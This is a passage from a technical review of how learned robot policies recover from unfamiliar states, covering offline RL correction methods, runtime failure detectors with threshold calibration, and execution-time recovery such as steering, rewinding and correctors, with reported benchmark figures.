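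### What do the noisy states contribute?

These methods also improve scores from ordinary starting states, but most of that gain may have little to do with recovery. Jiang, Yao and Tan took OSR apart on a HalfCheetah dataset that mixes medium and expert behaviour:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| CQL | 62.4 |
| CQL and behaviour cloning | 85.7 |
| OSR without noise | 92.3 |
| OSR | 94.7 |

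Cloning the recorded actions alongside CQL accounts for over two thirds of the improvement. The shifted states add only 2.4 points, and about 3 on the other two robots. Since these rollouts begin normally, the shifted states might help more after a robot is knocked, but the ablation doesn't test that.

Comparisons between the methods are also unreliable. OSR scored 63.7 when Mao and colleagues re-ran it on this kind of HalfCheetah data, well below SCAS's 91.7, but the original OSR paper reports a score slightly above SCAS's.

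SCAS's ablations further support choosing where to return. Setting α = 0, which made every familiar state an equally good destination, led to much worse results when a four-legged robot had to cross mazes. Removing the noise also hurt performance, though SCAS still kept the robot within the states covered by its data. On most tasks, SCAS did well even without maximising Q, presumably because the weighting already favours transitions to better states.

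### Corrections without rewards

SDC, OSR and SCAS all use rewards, which many sets of demonstrations lack. *CCIL* (Ke, Zhang et al., 2023) generates corrections for ordinary behaviour cloning, which doesn't need them. It also learns a dynamics model but uses it backwards, choosing an action and then solving for a state from which that action would lead to a recorded state.

CCIL has two techniques for generating training examples from the recording in which the gripper moves 1 cm, from 10 cm to 11 cm. One keeps the expert's action and finds the state, 9 cm, from which that action would reach 10 cm. The other changes the action slightly, say to 0.7 cm, and finds the state, 10.3 cm, from which the changed action would reach 11 cm. Each new example pairs a state outside the recording with an action that should lead back to a recorded state. The policy then learns from the original and generated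 examples together.

The dynamics model has to be right a little way beyond the demonstrations. Ke and colleagues rely on the fact that, in most physical situations, a small change in state or action changes the outcome only slightly. During training, they penalise the model where its predictions change too abruptly. For the technique that keeps the expert's action, they prove that

prediction error ≤ training error + (K₁ + K₂) × distance from the recorded state

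where K₁ and K₂ limit how quickly the true and the predicted movements can change from one state to the next. If the training error is 0.1 mm and K₁ + K₂ is 0.2 (both invented), the prediction can be off by 2.1 mm at a distance of 1 cm and by 10.1 mm at 5 cm.

The bound fails where the outcome changes suddenly, such as when a finger touches an object or lets go of it. CCIL discards such regions when it generates corrections. This avoids false examples, but CCIL therefore helps little with a missed grasp, where the outcome depends on contact. Ke and colleagues report better robustness to disturbances across 14 simulated tasks, including drone flying and walking.

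### Acting sensibly without returning

Another possibility is to help the policy choose good actions in unfamiliar states, whether or not they lead back. Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023), in *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that a diffusion policy can learn which actions are common in the data while ignoring the state. Outside the data, it then picks a common action that may not suit the situation. Their method, SRDP, adds a second output to the network, which has to reconstruct the state from the same internal features that the policy uses to produce actions:

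loss = error in predicting the noise + λ × error in reconstructing the state

The features therefore have to keep information about the state. As in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the policy also learns to favour actions with high Q-values.

In a test on a real robot arm, SRDP had to choose between two destinations, some vegetables and a coffee maker, based on where the hand started. The starting positions used in training covered only 4% of the test area. SRDP's destinations scored 0.07 on a measure of distance from the correct ones, compared with 0.28 without the reconstruction. But the arm made only one decision per trial, so errors could not compound.

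Ada and colleagues also tested SRDP in a simulated maze with data missing from three circular areas, one of them around the goal. It scored 35, and the diffusion policy it extends scored 13. The standard deviations over five runs were 28 and 15, so the difference could be due to chance. With complete data, both scored around 200, so both lost most of their performance when data was missing.

### Work since 2025

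Research on training a policy to return has continued, and Jiang, Jiang and Tan's 2026 comparison includes their own new method. Much other recent work tries to keep the policy inside its data. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates how densely the recordings cover each region and restricts policy updates to well-covered ones. Wang and colleagues add noise to a state or action, measure how badly a diffusion model reconstructs it, and treat a large error as a sign that it is unfamiliar. They use this measure to adjust the values of actions during training, but it could also help a policy return to familiar states.

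*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) follows up on the diffusion policy that SRDP extends and argues that its higher scores imply better handling of unfamiliar states, but the scores could also be higher because the policy enters fewer such states. A more direct test measured how far the policies' actions were from an expert's in states that the expert visited but the training data mostly lacked. The error fell only from 0.462 to 0.458 on one dataset and from 0.582 to 0.560 on another. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) lists outside disturbances among the causes of unfamiliar states but leaves them out of its scope.

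### Why a learned return may fail

A dynamics model is least reliable in the states where these methods use it. If SDC's or SCAS's model wrongly predicts that a command will bring the gripper back to familiar states, the policy learns that command. *Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels* (2024), which builds on CCIL, acknowledges that a learned model is reliable only near its data. SDC and SCAS reduce the risk by predicting only one step from states just outside the data. SCAS's scores rose as its model improved and then levelled off, so the model needn't be perfect, but Mao and colleagues measured the model's improvement on recorded states. They suggest using several models or a diffusion model instead. OSR has no forward model, but its inverse model also has to extrapolate.

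Staying so close to the data makes the practice states unlike most real failures. SCAS's noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, while each coordinate usually varies by about 1 across the data. If a gripper's position varied by 10 cm, the noise would typically shift it by 0.3 mm. But adding more noise can lower performance. When Jiang, Yao and Tan raised OSR's noise from 0.001 to 0.01 on a Hopper dataset, its score fell from 112.9 to 17.1. Zhang, Shao and colleagues saw a similar drop in SDC, which they explain by the recorded next state becoming too far away to be a useful target.

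Random noise also shifts every coordinate independently, whereas a missed grasp changes several in a particular way, with the fingers fully closed and the bowl still on the table. Even if the training included this state, the objective could teach the wrong response. Suppose the state consists of the heights of the gripper and the bowl, and the recording continues with both at 1 cm. After a miss, both are at 0. Lifting the empty gripper leads to (1, 0), which has a squared error of 1, while staying down to try again leads to (0, 0), which has a squared error of 2. The policy would learn to lift the empty gripper, like the simulated arm that missed its bowl and headed for the plate. Recovering takes several steps and at first looks like a move away from the target, so a one-step training target favors the wrong move, though a planner that searches several steps ahead during execution might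 find the right one.

Sometimes the recordings contain too little information to find a way back, or no way back exists. Jiang, Yao and Tan show a Walker2d robot that doesn't recover after 100 random actions, and they acknowledge that neither SDC nor OSR can bring a robot back from states far outside its training data.

A successful return can also become part of a loop. If the gripper goes back above the bowl and the policy repeats the same miss, the robot returns reliably but never finishes the task. SCAS's weighting partly counters this. The changes in value around a loop add up to zero, so at least one step must have a weight of 1 or less, while a recorded step towards the goal has a higher weight. But the weights can only change the policy's choice where the recordings show an alternative.

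They may also be too weak to get a robot out of a familiar state, such as the rest pose of Cowling's idle arm. If starting to move raises the value from 1 to 1.01, SCAS gives that step a weight of exp(5 × 0.01) = 1.05, compared with 1 for each step of waiting. Only one of the 84 or so opening frames of a recording contains a movement, so the return term, averaged over those frames, would favour a movement only about 1% as large as the recorded one. Maximising Q might still get the arm moving, but training it to return to familiar states would not, because the rest pose is already one of the most familiar states in the data.

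## How can an agent detect that it has left its data or is stuck?

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running policy and raises an alarm when it predicts or detects a failure. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images will miss Cowling's idle arm, because the arm's rest pose is among the most familiar states in the data. It may also interrupt the *VREgo* arm in new layouts that the arm handles well. Some monitors therefore also check whether the policy's plans are consistent or the task is progressing.

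### Is the observation unfamiliar?

Most detectors of unfamiliar observations work on the policy's embeddings of its camera images and joint readings. The simplest measure is the distance from the current embedding to its nearest neighbour in the training data. This distance treats all features alike, although a change of 0.5 may be normal in one and very unusual in another.

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let z be the current embedding, μ the average embedding in the data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Then

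d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 from the mean adds 0.25 to d² in the first and 25 in the second. But the formula treats the data as a single cloud around μ. If the embeddings form two equal clusters, perhaps for open and closed grippers, the point midway between their centres has d = 0 even though no recording comes near it, while its nearest-neighbour distance would be large.

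*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to VLAs. It uses the features just before the network's last layer to compute a distance for each future action in the chunk, then takes the largest. These policies generate actions from random noise, and different noise would also change the features, so the method always uses the same noise when computing the distances.

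Random network distillation needs no explicit distance to the data. One network, g, has random weights that never change, so it turns each embedding into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network, f, learns to reproduce those numbers on familiar data. The score is

‖f(z) − g(z)‖

Because f was trained only on familiar embeddings, its error is usually larger on unfamiliar ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses this error as one half of a detector called FIPER. FIPER sums the error over several recent steps, because policies can often cope with one odd observation.

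Seligmann and colleagues judge whether a state is familiar by comparing it with the demonstrations, whereas FIPER compares it with the policy's own successful rollouts. If a policy regularly succeeds after passing through a state that no demonstrator visited, only the first method marks that state as unfamiliar.

### Uncertain and inconsistent plans

FIPER's other half measures how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. From one observation, it samples B action chunks of H actions each and computes the action-chunk entropy:

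score = Ê(step 1) + Ê(step 2) + … + Ê(step H)

Here Ê(step i) is the estimated entropy of the B actions proposed for step i. The program estimates it by sorting the actions into bins and checking how evenly they fill the bins.

Variance would be a misleading measure of uncertainty here. Suppose a policy has two clear options, passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and half of its samples go 5 cm to each side. The standard deviation is 5 cm, but the samples fill only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. If eight samples instead fall into eight neighbouring bins, each 1 cm wide, the policy has no clear option. The entropy rises to 3 bits, but the standard deviation falls to 2.3 cm. FIPER raises an alarm only if both the entropy and the unfamiliarity score exceed their thresholds.

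This test needs a policy that samples its actions at random. ACT normally produces one fixed chunk per observation, so Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, compare successive plans instead. Their detector, TIDE, is short for Temporal Inter-chunk Discrepancy Estimate. If the old and new plans overlap for T steps and each action has D numbers, then

TIDE = (1 / TD) × Σ (old plan − new plan)²

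where the sum covers every number in the overlap. The old plan is a combination of earlier predictions for those steps. If it puts the hand at 1, 2 and 3 cm and the new plan does the same, TIDE is 0. If the new plan puts it at 1, 0 and −1 cm, TIDE is (0 + 4 + 16)/3 = 6.7. When this value exceeds a threshold, Rewind-IL moves the robot back to an earlier checkpoint.

Seligmann and colleagues use a similar measure but divide the disagreement by how far the plan moves the hand, since a small mismatch matters more in a slow, precise movement. They then smooth the result over time, because a policy can change its plan once and still succeed.

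An older method, STAC, compares whole distributions of plans. At each step it samples many chunks, measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of successive distributions, and sums these distances over the rollout. This is slow, taking 1.45 seconds per step with 256 chunks in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own learned score took about 0.04 seconds.

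### Is the task progressing?

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model that judges the robot's progress. The model receives a task description and a video of the camera images so far. It also receives the elapsed time, because a slow robot can look like a failing one. It reasons step by step about whether the robot is still getting closer to finishing. Sentinel stops the robot if either part raises an alarm. It detected over 97% of the failures of several diffusion policies in simulation and on real robots.

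Vision-language models are slow at judging whether a robot is failing. In a simulated test in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model took 2.3 seconds to judge each step. A robot that acts 20 times a second would take about 47 steps in that time. Agia argues that this kind of failure needs no immediate response, which is reasonable for a robot standing still but less so for one carrying a glass to the wrong place.

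A displacement test is much cheaper. If x(t) is the position of an object at step t, the monitor raises an alarm when

‖x(t) − x(t−k)‖ < a minimum distance

and the task is unfinished. Lee and colleagues used a rule of this kind to identify stalls after each rollout. A monitor could apply it during the rollout if it can track the block.

The window k has to be longer than any normal pause. Cowling's operators usually paused for more than a second before starting, so a one-second window would raise false alarms at the start of most normal rollouts. The monitor should track the block rather than the robot, because Lee and colleagues' pusher often kept moving during a stall. But the block also stays still while the arm approaches it normally, and it can move without any progress if the arm knocks it away. Counting completed subgoals, as Tao and colleagues did, avoids some of these problems.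 A simulator can report subgoals directly, but a real robot has to infer them from its cameras.

### Choosing the threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold, and conformal calibration is a way to set one using only successful rollouts. Suppose an engineer has 99 successes and will accept a false alarm in 5% of future ones. The engineer notes the highest score in each rollout and sorts the 99 values. With n rollouts and an accepted rate α, the threshold is the value at rank

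(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

which here is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new success comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%.

With ten rollouts, the method can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%. A 5% rate would require the 11th smallest of ten scores, which doesn't exist. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a score that never changes would satisfy it while missing every failure.

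A low false-alarm rate per frame can still produce false alarms in many successful rollouts. Zheng and colleagues pool the scores of all frames from ten successful rollouts and set the threshold so that about 0.1% of frames exceed it. A successful rollout of 500 frames then averages 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 false alarms. If the frames were independent, 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, of successes would contain at least one. But high scores probably come in bursts, because neighbouring frames are alike. With bursts of five frames, only about 10% of successes would be affected. Zheng and colleagues measured an even lower rate of 2%, but their calibration doesn't guarantee it. When they allowed 5% of frames to exceed the threshold, TIDE did no better than chance.

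Scores also change during a normal task, so a single threshold may be too strict at one stage and too lax at another. In FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues set the threshold at each time step to the average score of successful rollouts at that step plus a margin. They choose the margins so that a new successful rollout stays below the threshold from start to finish with the required probability.

### Tests from 2025

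These studies mostly report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. A monitor that always raises an alarm, or never raises one, scores 50%.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect with several scores, all based on successful runs alone. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. An engineer who had to choose a score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The most consistent score uses a network that learns to turn familiar observations into noise with a known distribution, so an unusually large output indicates an unfamiliar observation.

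On the real robot, changed conditions caused many false alarms. Xu and colleagues started some towel-folding rollouts with the towel crumpled and a spatula beside it. With alarm thresholds set from successes under ordinary conditions, some scores raised an alarm in nearly every successful rollout from these starts. Many of these successes were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest perhaps counting them as failures.

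FIPER reached 78% across three simulated and two real tasks, compared with 74% for action-chunk entropy alone and 67% for random network distillation alone. The version that Römer and colleagues favour detected 91% of failures but raised a false alarm in 35% of successes, and it uses a threshold that their guarantee does not cover. With a threshold that the guarantee covers, FIPER detected 72% of failures and raised a false alarm in 16% of successes.

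Even 16% is above the 1% to 10% rates they calibrated it for. The most likely reason is that the tests included successes with altered objects and starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also used the same rollouts to train the network and to set the threshold, which their proof does not allow.

### Unfamiliar does not mean failing

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) separate detecting shifted inputs from predicting failure. They tested a VLA in simulation and changed the starting conditions in seven ways, such as moving the camera or rewording the instruction. A classifier used the first image and the instruction to tell 1,400 shifted starts from 500 ordinary ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.945. This means that a randomly chosen shifted start gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one 94.5% of the time. The classifier had learned from examples of the same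 seven changes in other tasks. Nearest-neighbour distance, which used no such examples, reached 0.818.

The policy failed in 649 of the 1,400 shifted rollouts, or 46%. The failure rate was 77.5% with a moved camera and 27.5% with a changed object layout. A perfect detector of shifted inputs, with a ROC-AUC of 1, would flag all 1,400 rollouts. If we used those flags to predict failure, they would catch every failure but also include all 751 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

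Park and colleagues measured how well five detectors of unfamiliar states, including Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and random network distillation, detected failures on a real robot arm controlled by π0.5. Balanced accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.70 on tasks with cubes, and between 0.54 and 0.90 on kitchen tasks, even though the detectors had received examples of failures for comparison.

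So 0.945 measures how well changes in the starting conditions are detected, while 0.70 measures how well the robot's failures are predicted. The metrics also differ, since ROC-AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds and balanced accuracy depends on the threshold in use.

A detector can also have a high ROC-AUC and still raise frequent alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple classifier on a VLA's internal activity to recognise the steps just before a failure. Its ROC-AUC within failed rollouts was 0.972, although the test reused the tasks and starting states from training. With the threshold set so that only 5% of steps in normal conditions should exceed it, the classifier raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per episode with unaltered images. Some of these warnings may have been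 correct, since the policy succeeded in only 57 of 100 such episodes in the main test.

### Stalls with perfectly consistent plans

If an arm is stuck in place and every new plan is to stay there, the overlapping parts of successive plans are identical and TIDE is zero. STAC is also zero if the policy's distribution of plans doesn't change. Agia added the vision-language model to Sentinel for this reason, and Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a policy that is "confidently stopping".

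Entropy has a similar weakness. Chen, Brakel and colleagues found that a policy's actions vary less while it idles, which should lower the entropy. Since FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high, it could miss an idling policy even if the observation is clearly unfamiliar.

Successive plans also disagree little when an agent keeps postponing an action. When the *VREgo* arm replanned, the release was typically 40 steps away in its old plan and 48 in the new one. The two plans overlapped for 42 steps, so they disagreed only in the last three, and only about the gripper.

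TIDE can still catch a failure that leads to a stall if the policy changes its plan sharply when something first goes wrong. On six real two-armed tasks, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.95, compared with 0.58 to 0.78 for four other detectors. This result probably depends on few failures, as the policy failed in only 4 to 9 of 20 undisturbed rollouts per task. In towel folding, TIDE missed half of the failures. Zheng and colleagues explain that plans for handling cloth are less consistent even in successful rollouts, which makes failures harder to detect. They also note that policies that have drifted often keep producing consistent actions without making progress, and that if TIDE misses the first mistake, it may raise no alarm for the rest of the rollout.

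Measures of unfamiliarity can fill part of this gap. Seligmann and colleagues found that their Mahalanobis distance tended to detect more failures than plan consistency when a policy retried the same action endlessly, while consistency worked well when the robot moved jerkily. They raise an alarm if either score is too high, whereas FIPER requires both of its scores to be high. Using either score catches more kinds of failure, but if each gives a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, the combination can give one in up to 10%.

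### Early warnings, false alarms and failure data

The table compares detectors for which both error rates are available. The warning times for FIPER are averages over the failures it detected.

| Detector | Source of results | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm | Time of warning | Trained on failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, guaranteed threshold | Römer and colleagues | 72% | 16% | 47% of time limit | No |
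| FIPER, favoured threshold | Römer and colleagues | 91% | 35% | 30% of time limit | No |
| TIDE | Zheng and colleagues | 92% | 2% | – | No |
| FAIL-Detect | Zheng and colleagues | 91% | 34% | – | No |
| Random network distillation | Zheng and colleagues | 91% | 41% | – | No |
| VLA-Scope, single check | Zhu and colleagues | 71% | 13% | Step 60 of 220 | Yes |
| VLA-Scope, any alarm so far | Zhu and colleagues | 84% | 51% | By step 60 of 220 | Yes |

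The studies used different robots and tasks, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

False alarms matter more as the policy improves. If it succeeds in 90 of 100 rollouts, FIPER with its favoured threshold would detect about 9 of the 10 failures but also interrupt about 31 successes, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. TIDE, at its measured rates, would raise about 9 correct alarms and 2 false ones.

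The two VLA-Scope rows come from the same predictor, which estimates the risk of failure at every step from step 10 onwards. Checking it only at step 60 gives a false alarm in 13% of successful rollouts, but counting earlier alarms as well raises this to 51%. Its predictions look better at later steps, partly because successful rollouts end early. Only 7 of the 751 successes were still running by step 200, so knowing that a rollout was still running was nearly enough to identify it as a failure.

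Seligmann and colleagues propose a metric that rewards early detection. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with the fraction of the episode that has passed before the first alarm, counting a missed failure as 1. Lower scores are better. On simulated tasks with one VLA, STAC separated failures from successes almost perfectly but scored 0.31. Their own combined detector made more mistakes but scored 0.18 because it raised its alarms earlier.

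Training a detector on failures can help a lot if engineers can collect them safely. People had to label the deviations for RoboRecover's monitor, but the detector of Park and colleagues needs only the outcome of each rollout. It learns to score the most suspicious moment of a failed rollout higher than that of a successful one. On the real arm, its balanced accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.97, including on tasks it had not seen in training. But detectors trained on failures don't always do as well on new tasks. An earlier one scored 0.99 on the cube tasks used in training and 0.80 on new ones.

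## How can an agent escape during execution?

Once a monitor raises an alarm, a program can respond without retraining the policy. It can steer the next actions towards familiar states, move the arm back to an earlier position, let the policy act on a predicted scene, or bring in a corrector. Each response needs information that the policy lacks or doesn't use.

| Response | What it needs to know | What can go wrong |
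|---|---|---|
| Steer towards familiar states | Which states are familiar, and how actions change the state | The nearest familiar state may belong to the wrong stage of the task |
| Return to an earlier position | Which position was good, and whether the way back is clear | The objects stay where they are |
| Act on an imagined scene | How far the objects have moved, and what normally happens next | The policy cannot notice a new mistake |
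| Correct the failure | What went wrong, and how to fix it | The diagnosis is wrong, or the policy never learned the fix |

### Steering towards familiar states

Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, turned the idea of "more familiar" directly into a command for a robot arm. They trained an encoder E to convert each camera image into a point in three dimensions, so that moving the hand by a shifts the point by the same amount:

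E(next image) = E(image) + a

A second network estimates the density ρ(z), which is high where the demonstrations often passed near the point z. For a small movement a,

ρ(z + a) ≈ ρ(z) + a · ∇ρ(z)

Among all movements of the same length, the one along the gradient ∇ρ(z) raises the density most. Because movements of the hand and of the point are identical, the gradient is already a valid command:

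recovery action = η × ∇ρ(z)

where η sets the step size. The robot executes a weighted average of this action and the policy's own, and the policy's share grows with the density.

The density's gradient becomes very small far from the data. If the density is a single Gaussian with centre μ and standard deviation σ, its gradient is ρ(z) × (μ − z)/σ², which points towards the centre. With σ = 1 cm, this pull is about 30,000 times weaker at 5 cm from the centre than at 1 cm. Using the logarithm of the density removes the factor ρ(z), so the pull grows with distance. The published settings suggest that the experiments used the logarithm, since with ρ itself the recovery action's weight could never exceed 2%.

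On a real arm that had to drop a small cylinder into a larger one, the method raised success from 25% to 55% over 20 trials. When the experimenters first pushed the gripper in a random direction, the method raised success from 10% to 70%. In a pushing task, it raised success only from 20% to 25%. The density depends on an image from the start of the rollout and on whether the gripper is open or closed, so it doesn't change if an object moves later or if the closed gripper is empty.

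*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) proposed a filter that can wrap any policy and keep it near safe demonstrations, and tested it on two image-based tasks in simulation. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, instead adjust the policy's plan while the policy is still generating it. They measure unfamiliarity as the squared nearest-neighbour distance of the current embedding z:

δ(z) = ‖z − nearest demonstrated embedding‖²

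Below a threshold, the policy acts as usual. Above it, a learned dynamics model d predicts the embedding that a draft plan A would lead to, and the program changes the plan to bring this prediction closer to the demonstrations:

A ← A − step size × the gradient of δ(d(z, A)) with respect to A

The program guides a diffusion policy and intervenes only in the last denoising steps, for instance the last 10 of 100, when the draft already looks like a sensible plan.

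The dynamics model has to be accurate outside the demonstrations, so Sun and Song also train it on rollouts from partly trained versions of the policy. These rollouts don't need labels, but collecting them requires running the unfinished policy, so a fixed dataset is not enough. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Cloning | Cloning, retrained with its own successes | Latent Policy Barrier |
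|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56 | 65 | 65 |
| Transport | 68 | 79 | 85 |
| Tool Hang | 27 | 29 | 39 |
| Push-T | 51 | 59 | 65 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65 | 71 | 75 |

Sun and Song's method raises average success from 53% to 66%, but just adding the successful rollouts to the training data achieves 61%, so steering may account for less than half of the gain. CCIL, which generates corrective examples before deployment, averaged 51% in the same comparison, slightly below ordinary cloning. All these rollouts began normally, so they don't measure how often Sun and Song's method brings back a robot that has already strayed.

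*Interactive Diffusion Policy* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies Latent Policy Barrier to a robot that works beside people. When the robot's proximity sensors detect someone, a low-level controller moves the arm aside, often to a position that no demonstration contains. The method then guides the arm back to its task. The robot completed 91.3% of its tasks under various obstacle conditions. The training data for the dynamics model included real avoidance movements. After these movements, a person guided the arm whenever the policy could not resume the task.

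Steering can fail to turn on after a missed grasp. In a simplified example, the state consists of the gripper's height, its opening and the bowl's height, all in centimetres. In the demonstrations, the gripper closes on the bowl's rim at (0, 0.3, 0), and then the gripper and bowl rise together. If the gripper misses the rim, it closes completely and the state is (0, 0, 0). The squared distance from this state to a successful grasp is only 0.09, so the steering stays off.

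Suppose the policy then lifts the empty gripper to 5 cm. The nearest recorded state, with both gripper and bowl at 2.5 cm, is at a squared distance of about 12.6. If this exceeds the threshold, the steering lowers the gripper, because that reduces the distance. Once the gripper is back at the bowl, the state again looks like a successful grasp, so the steering switches off and the policy lifts the empty gripper again. The steering and the policy could alternate like this until time runs out. Learned embeddings measure distance differently, but they too can place a miss close to a successful grasp.

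### Moving the arm back

Rewind-IL, which Zheng and colleagues built around their TIDE detector, returns the arm to an earlier checkpoint in the same rollout. Before deployment, a vision-language model identifies moments in the demonstrations that the robot could return to, such as just after a grasp. The program keeps only demonstrations with the most common number of these moments, so that the third moment in one corresponds to the third in another. On average, it kept 96% of demonstrations.

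For each moment, the program stores the policy's embedding from the most typical demonstration, because an average over all demonstrations might describe a state that never occurred. In a simulated fridge-closing task, where the order of closing the doors varied between demonstrations, using the average lowered the success rate from 70% to 62%.

During a rollout, the program compares the current embedding with each stored one. Suppose the similarity to "cup grasped" climbs to 0.97 and then falls. After more than 30 steps (about one second) without a new maximum, the program treats the checkpoint as passed and keeps the joint positions that the policy commanded at the maximum. When TIDE raises an alarm, the arm moves straight to those positions, and the program deletes the old plans and restarts the policy. If someone has undone a step, the scene may again resemble an earlier checkpoint, and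 the program then returns to that one.

On six real two-armed tasks with 20 rollouts each, Rewind-IL raised average success from 66.7% to 80.0%. When an operator interfered in every rollout until a subtask visibly failed, it raised success from 18.3% to 76.7%. This gain depended heavily on where the arm returned to. When the arm moved back only until the alarm stopped, success under interference was 20.8%, hardly better than with no recovery. When FAIL-Detect's alarm replaced Rewind-IL's own, TIDE, and the checkpoints were kept, success was 67.5%.

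The operator nudged objects or reopened drawers, and the policy could usually handle the resulting scenes by repeating a step. However, moving the arm back does not restore objects that have spilled or moved, such as poured tea or a tipped bowl. RoboRecover's restarts avoid this problem only because the simulator also restores the objects. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to check the scene before a retry.

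Xiao and colleagues compared rewinding to an earlier stage with correcting the failure, using the same monitor for both. On three simulated tasks, rewinding to the end of the previous stage raised π0's success rate from 39.7% to 45.7%. Their correction method, CARE, reached 64.0%, but its policy had also trained on corrections, while the rewinding policy had trained on an equal number of ordinary examples.

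### Acting on an imagined scene

If someone moves a block just before the robot grasps it, the camera image may become unfamiliar even though the robot still needs the same hand movements in a different place. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Dreaming the Unseen* with the Dream Diffusion Policy (DDP), training a policy and a world model that share an encoder. During a rollout, DDP raises an alarm when the observed embedding differs too much from the one the world model predicted.

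Suppose the block moves 20 cm to the left. A separate tracking program measures the displacement, and the hand moves by the same amount, so the block is again in the expected position relative to the hand. The policy then acts on the world model's predictions, in which the block never moved, instead of the camera images. Once the gripper has closed, the hand carries the block 20 cm back to the right. If the real and predicted embeddings now agree, the policy returns to using the camera.

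In ten simulated tasks with displaced objects, DDP succeeded in 73.8% of rollouts. A similar policy that made the same hand shift but kept using the camera succeeded in 23.9%. These tests bypass DDP's detector, its tracker and the rules that end the imagined phase. Instead, a script moves the object at a fixed point in the rollout, shifts the hand by exactly the right amount and, where necessary, moves it back at another fixed point. The results therefore measure how well the policy acts on predictions, but not whether the robot could determine when to do so.

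The real-robot tests did use the detector and tracker. DDP succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with displaced objects, while the comparison policy succeeded in one. In undisturbed scenes, however, success fell from 90.0% to 76.7% when the policy ignored the camera after the initial observations and relied on predictions instead.

DDP also has to begin in a familiar scene, and Hu, Yao and colleagues report that it struggles with several disturbances in a row or a slipping gripper. If the block slips out while the policy is not using the camera, the world model may keep predicting that the gripper holds it, and the robot would then move to the target without the block.

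### Bringing in a corrector

CARE diagnoses errors and uses a policy trained to correct them. At the start of a task, GPT-4.1 divides it into stages and lists ordinary and corrective instructions for each. When the gripper closes, a monitor reconstructs the gripper and object in 3D from camera images. The monitor triggers a new grasp if the gripper's centre is too far from the object's, if the surfaces under the two fingers do not face each other, or if the fingers have closed all the way. The same policy carries out both kinds of instruction. If the stage still fails, the program tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

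Xiao and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately with π0 on five simulated tasks. The original policy succeeded in 31.6% of rollouts. Adding the monitor and its instructions raised this to 35.8%, training on corrections to 40.8%, and doing both to 54.8%. A correct diagnosis evidently helps little if the policy never learned the corrective movement. On a real two-armed robot, the full method raised success from 30.8% to 50.0%, with 100 trials on each of four tasks.

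Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, leave the original policy unchanged and train a small corrector for each known type of failure, such as a dropped can or an open toolbox lid. A vision-language model looks at recent images and selects a corrector. The robot then executes

action = original action + β × correction

where β is 1 if the model recognises a known failure with enough confidence, and 0 otherwise.

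The correctors learn in simulation from rewards for progress, and are rewarded for moving an object towards its target only once the gripper holds it. The original policy's average success rate in simulation was 36.7%. Correctors raised it to 48.3% without conditions of this kind and to 66.7% with them. On a real robot with substituted objects, such as tomatoes instead of pumpkins, success rose from 10.0% (6 of 60 trials) to 53.3% (32 of 60).

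This last test used new objects but known types of failure. If the robot meets an unknown type, the original policy continues unaided. The vision-language model correctly identified 84.6% of 117 failures, choosing only among failures of the current task. The identification test included no normal behaviour, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate. The model also works slowly, using five images taken 15 seconds apart.

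*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write a short scoring program for each stage of a task. For example, the score might rise as a planned hand position gets closer to a mug's handle. The gradient of this score is used to adjust the policy's draft plan, much as in Latent Policy Barrier, but it moves the plan towards the goal instead of towards familiar states. The policy still generates the plan, which should keep the movements plausible.

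On a benchmark with moved objects and changed instructions, VLS raised the success rate of a version of π0.5 from 23.7% to 36.8%. On a real arm placing an unfamiliar mug, the score rose from 0% to 40%, with half credit for just grasping the mug. These tests begin with an unfamiliar scene or instruction rather than after a failure, so they show how well VLS adapts to change but give little evidence of how well it gets a stuck robot moving again. Liu, Singh and colleagues report that the method adds substantial computing delays.

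### Calling a person or stopping

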